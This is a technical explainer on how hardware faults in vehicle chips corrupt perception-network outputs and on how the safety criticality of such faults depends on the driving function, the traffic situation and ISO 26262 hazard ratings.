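# Real-time safety criticality of neural networks in autonomous driving under hardware faults

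## Perception networks, vehicle computers and hardware faults

An automated vehicle observes the road through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Neural networks called perception networks turn the sensor data into a description of the scene, including objects, lanes and free space. The driving function is the application that acts on this description, such as emergency braking, lane centring or full automated driving. The perception networks and the driving function both run on chips inside the vehicle, and both have to finish on time, many times a second.

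A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a chip that can change a stored or computed value, or its timing. Many hardware faults have no visible effect, but some make a perception network miss a pedestrian or report one who is not there. The danger depends on the driving function, the traffic situation and how long the error lasts. Safety criticality is the degree to which a fault can make a given driving function violate a safety goal in a given situation. A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the vehicle, such as "no unintended full braking". The faults discussed here are accidental; those that attackers provoke on purpose are a matter for security engineering.

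### One camera frame, from the shutter to the brakes

Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second, lidars 10 to 20 scans and radars 10 to 30, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from the car maker Sony Honda Mobility whose cameras run at this rate. The computer works in 100-millisecond cycles, so roughly every third frame starts a pass through the processing chain.

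The perception network first extracts features from each camera image. A second stage projects those features onto a view of the road from above and fuses them with lidar and radar data. The output consists of three-dimensional objects, lanes and a grid of occupied space. Tracking software follows objects and lanes from one cycle to the next, and a merging step adds the results of auxiliary networks, such as the traffic-sign reader. A neural-network planner then produces a trajectory of 50 points, one for every tenth of a second over the next five seconds. A motion controller turns the trajectory into commands for the vehicle. The chain takes 296 milliseconds on average from the camera shutter to the finished plan. A car at 100 km/h covers about 8 metres in that time, before the controller starts to act on the frame.

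The same computer also runs an "end-to-end" path, which computes a trajectory directly from the bird's-eye features. In the deployment that Saito and colleagues describe, the vehicle normally follows this path, while the longer chain monitors whether the vehicle keeps to its route and the traffic rules. Both paths use the same bird's-eye features, so a fault early in the network can distort both the driving output and the monitoring.

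Simpler driver-assistance systems have a similar structure. In openpilot, an open-source driving assistant, one network outputs a desired path along with lane lines and the cars ahead, according to its developers' description, *How Does openpilot Work?*. Planning software converts these into curvature and acceleration, and a control loop running 100 times a second sends the commands over the car's data bus. At that rate, the loop acts on each network output more than once, even when the output is wrong.

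### Where the numbers sit in the chip

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. These results, called intermediate values or activations, change with every frame.

Each of the two main chips in the Sony Honda computer combines ordinary processor cores with a neural processing unit, and the two share 24 gigabytes of working memory. NVIDIA states that its current development computer for vehicles, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 gigabytes of working memory and 256 gigabytes of flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. Software usually copies the weights from flash into working memory at start-up and leaves them there for the drive. During each pass, the accelerator fetches them piece by piece into much smaller memories beside its arithmetic units. In the robotics version of the Thor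 chip, for example, each vector unit in the vision accelerator has 512 kilobytes of local memory, according to RidgeRun's *SoM Overview to NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor*. Intermediate values stay in such local memories when they fit and go to working memory when they do not.

Working memory and caches also hold the program's instructions. A register called the program counter holds the address of the next instruction, and short records called descriptors specify which block of data the copying hardware should move and where. A flipped bit in one of these can send the program to the wrong instruction or give a layer the wrong data. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that simulations cannot reproduce this corruption if they flip bits only in a network's values.

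### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

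When a particle disturbs a memory cell that stores a network weight, the disturbance is the fault and the resulting wrong weight is the error. If the network then omits a pedestrian from its object list, the network has failed. For the vehicle, the omission is still only an internal error, and the vehicle fails when it does not brake. A component's failure is thus a fault for the system that contains it, so any claim that a fault "caused a failure" needs to specify which level of the system failed.

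The effects of a hardware fault can be masked at any stage before they cause a failure. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj et al., 2026) distinguishes masking in hardware, in software and in the rest of the system. A program may overwrite the wrong value before reading it, a later layer may discard it, or a tracker may ignore the gap when an object vanishes for a single frame. A fault can also lie dormant. For example, a memory cell stuck at 1 does no harm while the correct value is 1.

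### Kinds of fault and their causes

A transient fault occurs once and leaves no physical damage, although the wrong value stays until something overwrites it. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on fault recovery in language model training, names three contributors: high-energy particles from cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and operation at low voltage. The fault can corrupt anything from a single bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells. As transistors shrink, memory cells generally hold each bit with less charge, so a weaker disturbance can flip it. *DRIFT* (2026) explains the effect of low voltage in chips that trade voltage against speed. Signals take longer to cross the circuit, and if one has not settled when the clock ticks, the chip captures a wrong result.

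A permanent fault persists in the hardware, typically as a stuck-at fault, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of defective graphics processors, attributes permanent faults to manufacturing defects missed by production tests, weak structures that fail early in service, and ageing. One ageing mechanism is electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of the wiring. Heat and electromagnetic fields also contribute to permanent faults, according to Munir (2026) in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*.

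An intermittent fault comes and goes. *LLM-PRISM* uses the term for a lasting weakness that appears only at certain voltages or clock frequencies, which makes it hard to reproduce in a workshop. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more broadly and include transient faults. Hardware faults are a greater concern for automated driving than for older car electronics because perception networks need fast chips, and Hegde and colleagues report that chips made with processes of 7 nanometres and below are more susceptible to faults than those previously used in cars.

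ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, according to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably in an individual chip but follows a probability distribution across many chips. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance. For example, a design mistake in a processor is present in every copy. Running the same computation on two identical chips therefore helps against random faults but does little against a design fault they share.

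Engineers state random failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Suppose a chip rated at 100 FIT is installed in a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. The fleet would accumulate 400 million hours and could expect 40 such failures annually, though any single owner would almost certainly never see one. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide to the company's safety analysis software, uses FIT with a constant failure rate, a convenient assumption that ageing chips do not strictly follow.

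### What can follow from a fault

A fault that reaches the software can have four outcomes. It may not affect the output. It may cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong output that no check has flagged. It may cause a detected uncorrectable error, which the system notices but cannot repair immediately, so it must respond in another way. Or it may make the program crash or hang.

Whether an error is silent or detected depends on the checks in place. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, count an error in an object detector as detected when the computation produces an infinity or "not a number", the special code for an undefined result. Those values are easy to recognise, but only if the software checks for them. A hang can also go unnoticed. Avižienis and colleagues count an output that stops changing as a halting failure, and a planner that does not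 check the age of its object list can process a frozen list as if it showed a quiet road.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and 23 fraction bits that encode a number *m* from 1 up to just under 2. For ordinary values, the number they represent is

(−1)^*s* × *m* × 2^(*e* − 127).

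For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, *m* is 1 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit, which has a place value of 128, raises *e* to 254 and changes the value to 2^127.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

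Nearly all the danger comes from flips in the top exponent bit. This bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and the weights of trained networks mostly lie in that range, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous. If the weight's magnitude was between 1 and 2, the flip produces an infinity or "not a number", which a check can catch. If it was 0.5, the flip produces a valid number that passes the same check, at least until later arithmetic overflows. Flips in the fraction bits had no relevant effect on the object detectors that Qutub and colleagues tested.

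Many vehicle networks run on 8-bit integers instead, since they need less memory and energy. Thor's graphics processor supports formats from 32 bits down to 4, according to NVIDIA. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. One bit flip can change that number by at most 128 steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 85 that becomes −43 when its top bit flips. Such a change may still be enough to alter a decision, but the weight cannot leave the format's range. *MCEL* (2026) sets out this bound for integer formats in general.

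Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, put the contrast into formulas. They consider a single neuron with inputs *x*, whose *B*-bit integer weights suffer independent flips with a small probability *p* per bit. The expected squared error of its output is then approximately

*p* × (4^*B* − 1)/3 × (sum of the squared inputs).

For 8 bits, the middle factor is 21,845 squared integer steps, and the top bit alone contributes 128² = 16,384, or three quarters. Floating point has no comparably small bound, because a flipped exponent bit multiplies the weight instead of adding a limited amount. The formula assumes isolated flips, and Bacellar and colleagues warn against applying it to stuck cells or to bursts that hit many bits at once. It also leaves out the scale factors. Networks often keep these in floating point, where one corrupted exponent bit would distort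 every weight that shares the factor.

### How long the wrong value lasts

Transient faults in weights and in intermediate values have similar causes but can differ in how long their effects last. *AFarePart* (2025), a paper on dividing networks among accelerators, attributes weight faults to corrupted memory and noisy transmission, and faults in intermediate values to noisy interconnects, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference. Processing the next frame overwrites intermediate values, which usually removes the error. The error can persist in networks that carry features forward from frame to frame, and in trackers, which may continue tracking a false object after the network stops detecting it.

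Nothing overwrites a weight in working memory during normal driving. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that a transient flip there behaves like a persistent fault. If the network makes ten passes a second, a weight that flips ten minutes before the end of a trip is used in 6,000 passes. Some outputs may still be correct, because the effect also depends on the image, but the error remains until software reloads the weight from flash. If the flip corrupts only the temporary copy beside the arithmetic units, the next fetch from working memory repairs it.

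In their transient-fault tests, Qutub and colleagues remove the flipped bit after a single image, for both weights and intermediate values. Their transient results therefore describe one bad frame, but a flipped bit in a weight held in working memory would also affect many later frames.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory is the standard protection for stored values. It commonly uses a code called SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), which typically adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word. Each check bit records whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the word, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The sets overlap so that each single-bit error produces a unique pattern of mismatches, which the controller uses to find the wrong bit and flip it back. Two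 wrong bits produce a pattern that matches no single-bit error, so the controller detects the error but cannot locate the wrong bits. This is called a detected uncorrectable error. Three or more wrong bits can produce the same pattern as a single-bit error, in which case the controller makes a false correction and the error goes undetected.

A 64-bit word holds two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones. Zhao and colleagues flip two bits at a time in their experiments because SECDED cannot correct such pairs. It still detects them when both bits lie in the same word, so on protected memory their scenario leads to silent corruption only if nothing responds to the detected error. A stuck bit weakens the protection further because the code uses its one correction on that bit at every read, so a later transient flip in the same word cannot be corrected.

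The larger gap is in coverage. Qutub and colleagues note that designers usually protect only selected elements because of the cost, and Bacellar and colleagues add that low-power accelerators often lack the energy and chip area for the stronger codes found in servers. The code also does not check arithmetic. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with matching check bits and later returns it as correct.

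## Why criticality depends on the driving function and the situation

Some wrong values get past the memory checks and change what the perception network reports, but not every such change endangers anyone.

### What safety criticality measures

Safety criticality ties a fault to one driving function, one safety goal and one situation. To put a number on it, imagine running the same situation many times with the fault and many times without it. The criticality is the difference between two probabilities:

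P(goal violated | fault, network, function, situation) − P(goal violated | no fault, network, function, situation).

The subtraction is necessary because vehicles with fault-free chips also crash. The result can be negative if a wrong output makes the vehicle drive more cautiously. Each safety goal has its own value. A full risk estimate also needs the severity of the harm, since hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for no reason.

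Three other quantities are easy to confuse with criticality. Vulnerability is the probability that a fault changes the network's output, however the vehicle uses that output. Accuracy loss is the drop in the network's average score on a set of test images. Corruption size is the difference between the faulty value and the correct one.

In chip testing, whether a fault is "critical" depends on the size of the numerical error it can cause. *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) treats circuit faults as critical if they affect the sign, exponent or upper fraction bits of a number, because they can introduce large errors, and treats faults in the lowest fraction bits as non-critical. This helps to decide whether a slightly defective chip is still usable, but it doesn't account for the effect on the vehicle. Even a very large wrong value does no harm if a later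 layer discards it, and a modest one may move a pedestrian's box out of the car's lane.

A network can also be vulnerable to faults that barely change its average accuracy. Qutub and colleagues flipped single bits in the intermediate values of Faster R-CNN, an object detector, while it processed street scenes. Average precision, the standard detection score, changed by less than 0.1%. Yet the flips corrupted 0.7% of the images, and in those the detector lost about a third of its correct detections on average. Criticality depends on what the car was doing at the time as well as on how many images were corrupted.

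### The argument that criticality is a relation

The argument has four premises:

1. One perception output can feed several driving functions.
2. These functions have different hazards and therefore different safety goals.
3. The same wrong output can make one function violate its goal and leave another unaffected.
4. For any one function, the same wrong output can be dangerous in one traffic situation and harmless in another.

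How critical a fault is depends on the fault, the network, the driving function and the situation. A number computed from only the fault and the network cannot measure criticality, because that number stays the same when the function or the situation changes.

Driving functions commonly share a network's output. In openpilot, for example, a single network supplies the desired path, the lane lines and the cars ahead. If a fault shifts a detected lane line half a metre to the left, a lane-centring function will steer towards the wrong place, but an emergency-braking function that uses only the object list will behave normally. If the fault instead adds a stationary car to the object list, the emergency brake may trigger while lane centring continues normally.

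Safety engineers already treat hazards this way. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes a hazardous event as a combination of a known hazard and specific circumstances in a scenario. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, apply the idea to perception and make it formal. They represent a drive as a sequence of snapshots of the vehicle and its surroundings. A "hazardous misperception pattern" is then a pair of conditions. One describes a scenario in which a particular behaviour of the vehicle would end in a crash, and the other describes the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. A drive *d* fits the pattern if

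scenario(*d*) is true, and errors(*d′*) is true for some part *d′* of *d*.

In one example, a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches from the front. If the network misses the oncoming car for several frames, or misjudges its position or speed, the waiting car may turn too early. The same errors do not fit this pattern if the car is driving straight on. The pattern also covers how long the errors last, because it refers to sequences of frames.

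### Hard cases

An emergency braking system can fail by missing a real pedestrian or by braking for one who is not there. With an attentive driver at the wheel, false braking can be the worse error, because the driver may still brake for a missed pedestrian, while a needless hard stop could cause a lorry close behind to hit the car. Without a driver, nobody else will brake for the pedestrian, so missing one will often be worse.

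In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and phantom objects by 2.2, from a baseline of about one in a hundred. The odds depended even more on which car the error concerned. These errors multiplied the odds by 6.1 if they concerned the first car in the cross traffic, but cut them to about a quarter of the baseline if they concerned the third. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference between the cars to the layout of the test and expect it to change with other speeds or starting positions, so the factors don't hold for missed and phantom objects in general.

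In *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, Huang and Liu (2023) point out that misreading a red traffic light as green has the same effect on a classifier's accuracy as misreading green as red, but completely different consequences for safety. Reading red as green can send a driverless car into crossing traffic, whereas reading green as red makes it stop where the drivers behind expect it to continue, which is usually a nuisance but occasionally causes a rear-end collision. Neither error affects a lane-centring function that ignores traffic lights. Whether an error violates a safety goal also depends on how the goal is worded. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction violates "never enter on red" but not "never collide with crossing traffic".

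*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same ranking of class confusions in every situation, for a network that classifies images from traffic cameras. It counts a confusion as critical if the predicted class is less vulnerable than the true one, such as when a pedestrian is classified as "car" or "background". The reverse counts as non-critical because it typically leads to similar or more cautious behaviour. By this rule, less than 41% of the wrong outputs caused by weight faults were critical, and less than 78% of those caused by faults in intermediate values. The ranking is more informative than accuracy, but it is valid only if caution is always safe. Under the goal "no unintended full braking", mistaking background for a pedestrian is dangerous.

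Standard scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement is similarly less dangerous than missing one in the lane, but the pedestrian on the pavement may step off it, so the miss is harmless only if the network recovers in time. Criticality therefore depends on the next few seconds as well as the current frame. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that once the gap to the car ahead has become too short, even a small prediction error may trigger unintended acceleration and a collision.

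**Car park or motorway.** Suppose a fault hides a stationary obstacle until it is 20 metres away. Kaul and colleagues calculate the constant braking that a car needs to avoid an object moving at steady speed as

*a* = Δ*v*² / (2 × (*R* − Δ*v* × *t*)),

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. At 10 km/h the car needs 0.2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 50 km/h it needs 6.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. At 100 km/h it needs 33 m/s², more than three times the 10 m/s² that they take as the physical limit, so braking can no longer prevent the collision.

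Formal ratings show the same dependence. ISO 26262 grades safety goals by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, and labels hazards QM if they need only ordinary quality management. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed a system that uses sensors installed in a depot to move driverless delivery vans around it. They rated the goal of detecting obstacles in a van's path QM below 10 mph where pedestrian access was restricted. At 10 to 25 mph, the rating rose to ASIL A with restricted access and to ASIL C where people could walk about freely.

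Criticality also depends on the manoeuvre. In tests reported in *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a driving computer that lost 10% of its camera frames completed 94% of its missions when following another vehicle but only 55% when overtaking. Lost frames are a sensor fault rather than a flipped bit, but the same software ran in both cases.

**With or without a driver.** ISO 26262 accounts for human intervention through controllability, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains as the ability of an average driver in suitable condition to avoid the harm. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner apply controllability to perception networks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). They rate false obstacles C2 because the driver can possibly regain control. They rate misclassifications that an attacker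 provokes C3, the least controllable class, because vehicles at SAE Level 4 and above do not rely on a driver as a fallback.

Their analysis does not concern hardware faults, but a false obstacle affects the planner in the same way whatever its cause. Their reason for choosing C2 does not apply to a driverless robotaxi. Nascimento and colleagues note that people who monitor automation often lose vigilance and react late, so a supervising driver is not a dependable safeguard either.

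### Scoring each object by its relevance

If errors differ this much in their consequences, a test can weight them accordingly. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose an object criticality model that gives every object a weight between 0 and 1. It assumes that the car and the object keep their current velocities, and uses three quantities:

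- *d*, the current distance between them
- *r*, the smallest distance they will reach
- Δ*t*, the time until they reach it.

Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer counts, written *D*, *R* and *T*. The three partial scores are

κ_d = max(0, 1 − (*d*/*D*)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (*r*/*R*)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (Δ*t*/*T*)²)

and the combined weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

The combined weight is high if any one score is high. If the object is moving away, κ_r and κ_t are zero and only the distance counts. If its velocity is unknown, both are set to 1 as a precaution.

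For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. The distance *d* is 20.4 metres, *r* is 4 metres and Δ*t* is 2 seconds. With respective limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, the partial scores are 0.54, 0.96 and 0.94, which combine to 0.999. With limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, the partial scores are 0.33, 0.36 and 0, which combine to 0.57. The table compares this pedestrian with two other objects.

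| Object, 20 m ahead | κ with limits 30 m, 20 m, 8 s | κ with limits 25 m, 5 m, 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the car's path | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian standing 4 m to the side | 0.999 | 0.57 |
| Car ahead, pulling away | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The two pedestrians get clearly different scores under the narrow limits but similar scores under the wide ones, which may be right for a street where people step off the pavement. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the requirements of the target application should determine the limits. An object therefore has no fixed score in the model until someone has specified what the detector is for, as the relational argument implies.

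The weights then replace counts in two standard measures. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Safety-weighted recall weights each object by its κ, so missing a more dangerous object lowers it more. A ghost lowers reliability-weighted precision more if it appears close or on a collision course, because it is more likely to interrupt the drive. Suppose the detector misses one of the three objects in the table and locates the other two perfectly. Ordinary recall is 0.67 whichever object it misses. With the narrow limits, safety-weighted recall is 0.81 if it misses the departing car and 0.48 if it misses the pedestrian in the path.

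The choice of measure affects which detector looks best. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes, under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the average-precision ranking in 567 combinations with the strictest rule for matching detections to real cars, and in 1,425 with the loosest.

The model ignores lanes, acceleration and the planner's reaction, and κ is not a probability of a crash. An object exactly on a collision course scores 1 at any distance, because κ_r alone is then 1. The comparison covered ordinary detection errors, so applying the model to hardware faults would require computing the measures with and without the fault.

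### How well such scores predict collisions

Kaul and colleagues express detection errors in terms of braking demand. For a missed object, they take the highest braking demand during the miss. For a ghost, an object that isn't there, they multiply the average braking demand by the ghost's duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In one recording, a ghost car stayed in the output for 19 seconds. The braking demand was gentle, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

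Across three detection systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for criticality. The remaining errors probably still overstate the danger, because the collision check ignores lanes. On nuScenes, around 90% of the missed cars marked as critical were to the side of the self-driving car's path. The scores are recommended for finding errors worth examining, not for replacing driving tests.

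Other scores account for more of the situation. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes an object's size and the damage that a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in objects and lanes, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that significantly affect motion planning. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) measures how detections affect the driving task. When this measure and the standard ones disagreed about a scene, human judges agreed with this measure 79% of the time.

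Collisions are stronger evidence than human agreement, but the collision results are less favourable to planner-based measures. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, connected 16 detectors to the same planner and drove each through 36 simulated routes. Plain average precision correlated at 0.90 with the number of collisions, while the better of two measures based on changes in the planned path reached only 0.77. Average precision weighted towards nearby objects did best, at 0.955.

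This is evidence that accuracy matters for safety, but it doesn't refute the argument that criticality depends on the driving function and the situation. All 16 detectors fed the same planner on the same routes, so neither the function nor the mix of situations varied. The correlation is also between averages for each detector, and a hardware fault can ruin a few frames while barely changing the average, as it did with Faster R-CNN. For networks that output driving commands directly, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a very weak correlation between the average squared prediction error and driving quality.

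### The case for treating every change as critical

A practical weakness of the relational view is that someone has to list the situations. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) warns that relying on expert knowledge alone might miss scenarios and lead to unsafe systems. The formal approach of Salay and colleagues has the same weakness, because its safety argument needs a guarantee that the patterns cover all hazardous misperceptions. A car on public roads will meet situations that nobody listed. If an engineer dismisses a fault because the missed pedestrian was on the pavement, the network may next miss a pedestrian in the road. It seems safer to treat every fault that changes the output as critical.

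Qutub and colleagues apply a version of this rule. They count an image as silently corrupted if a fault changes the number of false or missed detections, even if the change corrects an existing mistake.

The rule has a mathematical basis. If a fault acts only through the network's output, including its timing, and the output stays the same, the vehicle behaves as it would have without the fault. The criticality therefore cannot exceed the probability that the output changes at some point during the situation. This upper limit holds for every driving function, including those the manufacturer adds later, so it is useful to chip makers who do not yet know how customers will use the chip. However, it applies to each situation separately. The probability can be low on average over the test images but much higher at night or in rain, so the rule still depends on a good choice of images.

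The main drawback is wasted protection. *SafeGen* (2026), which deals with faults in automotive circuits, argues that judging faults only by whether they are observable means reinforcing harmless parts of a circuit as much as critical ones. The figures from Kaul and colleagues suggest that the waste could be large, although errors from hardware faults may be distributed differently from ordinary detection errors. The rule also cannot set priorities, since it treats a red light misread as green the same as a green light misread as red. And if the vehicle makes an emergency stop for every change it detects, it will sometimes brake hard on a motorway because of a harmless error.

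The rule also requires judgements about the function, because someone must decide what counts as a change. Huang and Liu ignore differences below 0.01 in their network's driving commands. Qutub and colleagues accept a detected box if the area it shares with the real object's box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A shift within that tolerance could still move a nearby cyclist's box out of the car's lane.

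A reasonable compromise is to treat every changed output as critical unless engineers can show that, for a specific driving function and a limited set of situations, the change cannot lead to a violation of a safety goal. This is feasible for slow vans in a depot with restricted access, where engineers can list most of what might happen. They could justify far fewer exceptions for a robotaxi in city traffic.

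## From a hazard on the road to a limit on chip failures

To show that a fault cannot violate a safety goal, engineers need to know what the goals are and how often the hardware is allowed to violate them. ISO 26262 provides a procedure for determining both. It starts with something the vehicle might do wrong on the road and ends with a maximum failure rate for the electronics.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from December 2018. ISO (2018) marks Part 5, the hardware volume, as "to be revised", and ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on a draft successor on 14 October 2026. Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, has been under revision since October 2024, according to DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-3*. The 2018 grades and targets apply until the new edition appears.

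### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers first define the "item", the system that provides a vehicle-level function such as emergency braking. They then list the ways it could misbehave and the situations in which this would matter. Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety* explains that the analysis covers features of the vehicle, not individual components. A hazard is therefore an event like "the car brakes for no reason" rather than "the accelerator chip fails".

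The cause of the misbehaviour does not matter at this stage. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They point out that a flipped bit, a software bug and a misclassification can all lead to the same false braking, so they rate the braking once for all three.

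Each hazardous event, meaning a misbehaviour in a particular situation, receives three grades:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and describes how often the vehicle is in the situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved can hardly prevent the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three grades into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the same conversion as a sum. If the three numbers add up to 10, the event is ASIL D. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any grade, gives only QM. Engineers then write a safety goal for every event with an ASIL and assign the goal the same ASIL.

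### Missing braking and unintended braking

In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) rated the hazard of an emergency brake failing to act. In 12 standard test situations, they switched the brake off without warning and had a simulated driver continue without braking. They based severity on the speed difference at impact, with S3 from 36 km/h upwards, and controllability on the time to collision. A situation received C1 if a real driver would have at least four seconds to react, and C3 if the driver would have less than three. They set exposure to E4 throughout, so they did not need traffic statistics.

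The table shows five of the tests. The last column changes controllability to C3, as it would be for a vehicle with nobody ready to brake, and keeps the other grades the same.

| Situation | Speed difference at impact | Time to collision | ASIL with driver | ASIL without driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, approached at 50 km/h | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | B | D |
| Car 40 m ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 44 km/h | 4.3 s | B | D |
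| Car 12 m ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | D | D |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes at 2 m/s² | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | A | B |
| Moving car, approached at 50 km/h | 21 km/h | 28 s | QM | B |

Across all 12 tests, removing the driver raises the number of ASIL D ratings from one to eight. Sini and Violante rate the safety goal as a whole ASIL B despite the one D rating with a driver, arguing that the driver in that test misused the assistance system by deliberately closing the gap to 12 metres. The maker of a driverless car could not use this argument, because the car chooses its own gap.

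Their study leaves out unintended braking. Suppose a car brakes fully for a phantom obstacle on a busy motorway with a lorry close behind. The crash could be fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4), and the lorry driver has almost no time to react (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D even if the braking car's driver is attentive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that rear-end collisions after false braking are not generally controllable or inherently harmless. If the system can only brake gently or briefly, the lorry driver has a better chance of avoiding a crash, and a controllability rating of C2 would lower the hazard to ASIL C. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under ASIL C.

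Unintended full braking can therefore carry a stricter ASIL than missing braking when the car has a driver. Without a driver, both can be ASIL D, and a design that reduces phantom braking by ignoring doubtful obstacles exchanges one ASIL D hazard for another. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) also found in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* that the ASIL of some hazards depends on the malfunction and the level of automation.

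The driver also affects which components must meet the hazard's ASIL. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant that could steer out of the lane with extreme force. No driver could control that, so the hazard is rated ASIL D, but a simple steering limiter can prevent it without any knowledge of the road. The driver can correct the milder steering errors that remain, and these are usually rated only QM. The perception network can therefore run on hardware with no ASIL for this hazard. At Level 3 and above, no driver is there to correct the milder errors, so the perception network and its chip must meet the safety requirements themselves.

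A hazard can still rate below ASIL D when the driver can't be relied on to intervene. Werling and colleagues rate a collision with a car that partly blocks the lane as S3 and C3, but they estimate that their traffic-jam system would meet this situation only once in 50 operating hours. They therefore rate the exposure as E2, which gives ASIL B.

### From the safety goal to the chip

Engineers break the safety goal down into requirements for the system, and then for its hardware and software. For the goal "no unintended full braking", a system requirement might be that no single unconfirmed object may trigger full braking. The camera computer could then be required to flag corrupted object lists, and the accelerator to detect double-bit errors in its weight memory. Each requirement also needs a deadline, which follows from the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to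 a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

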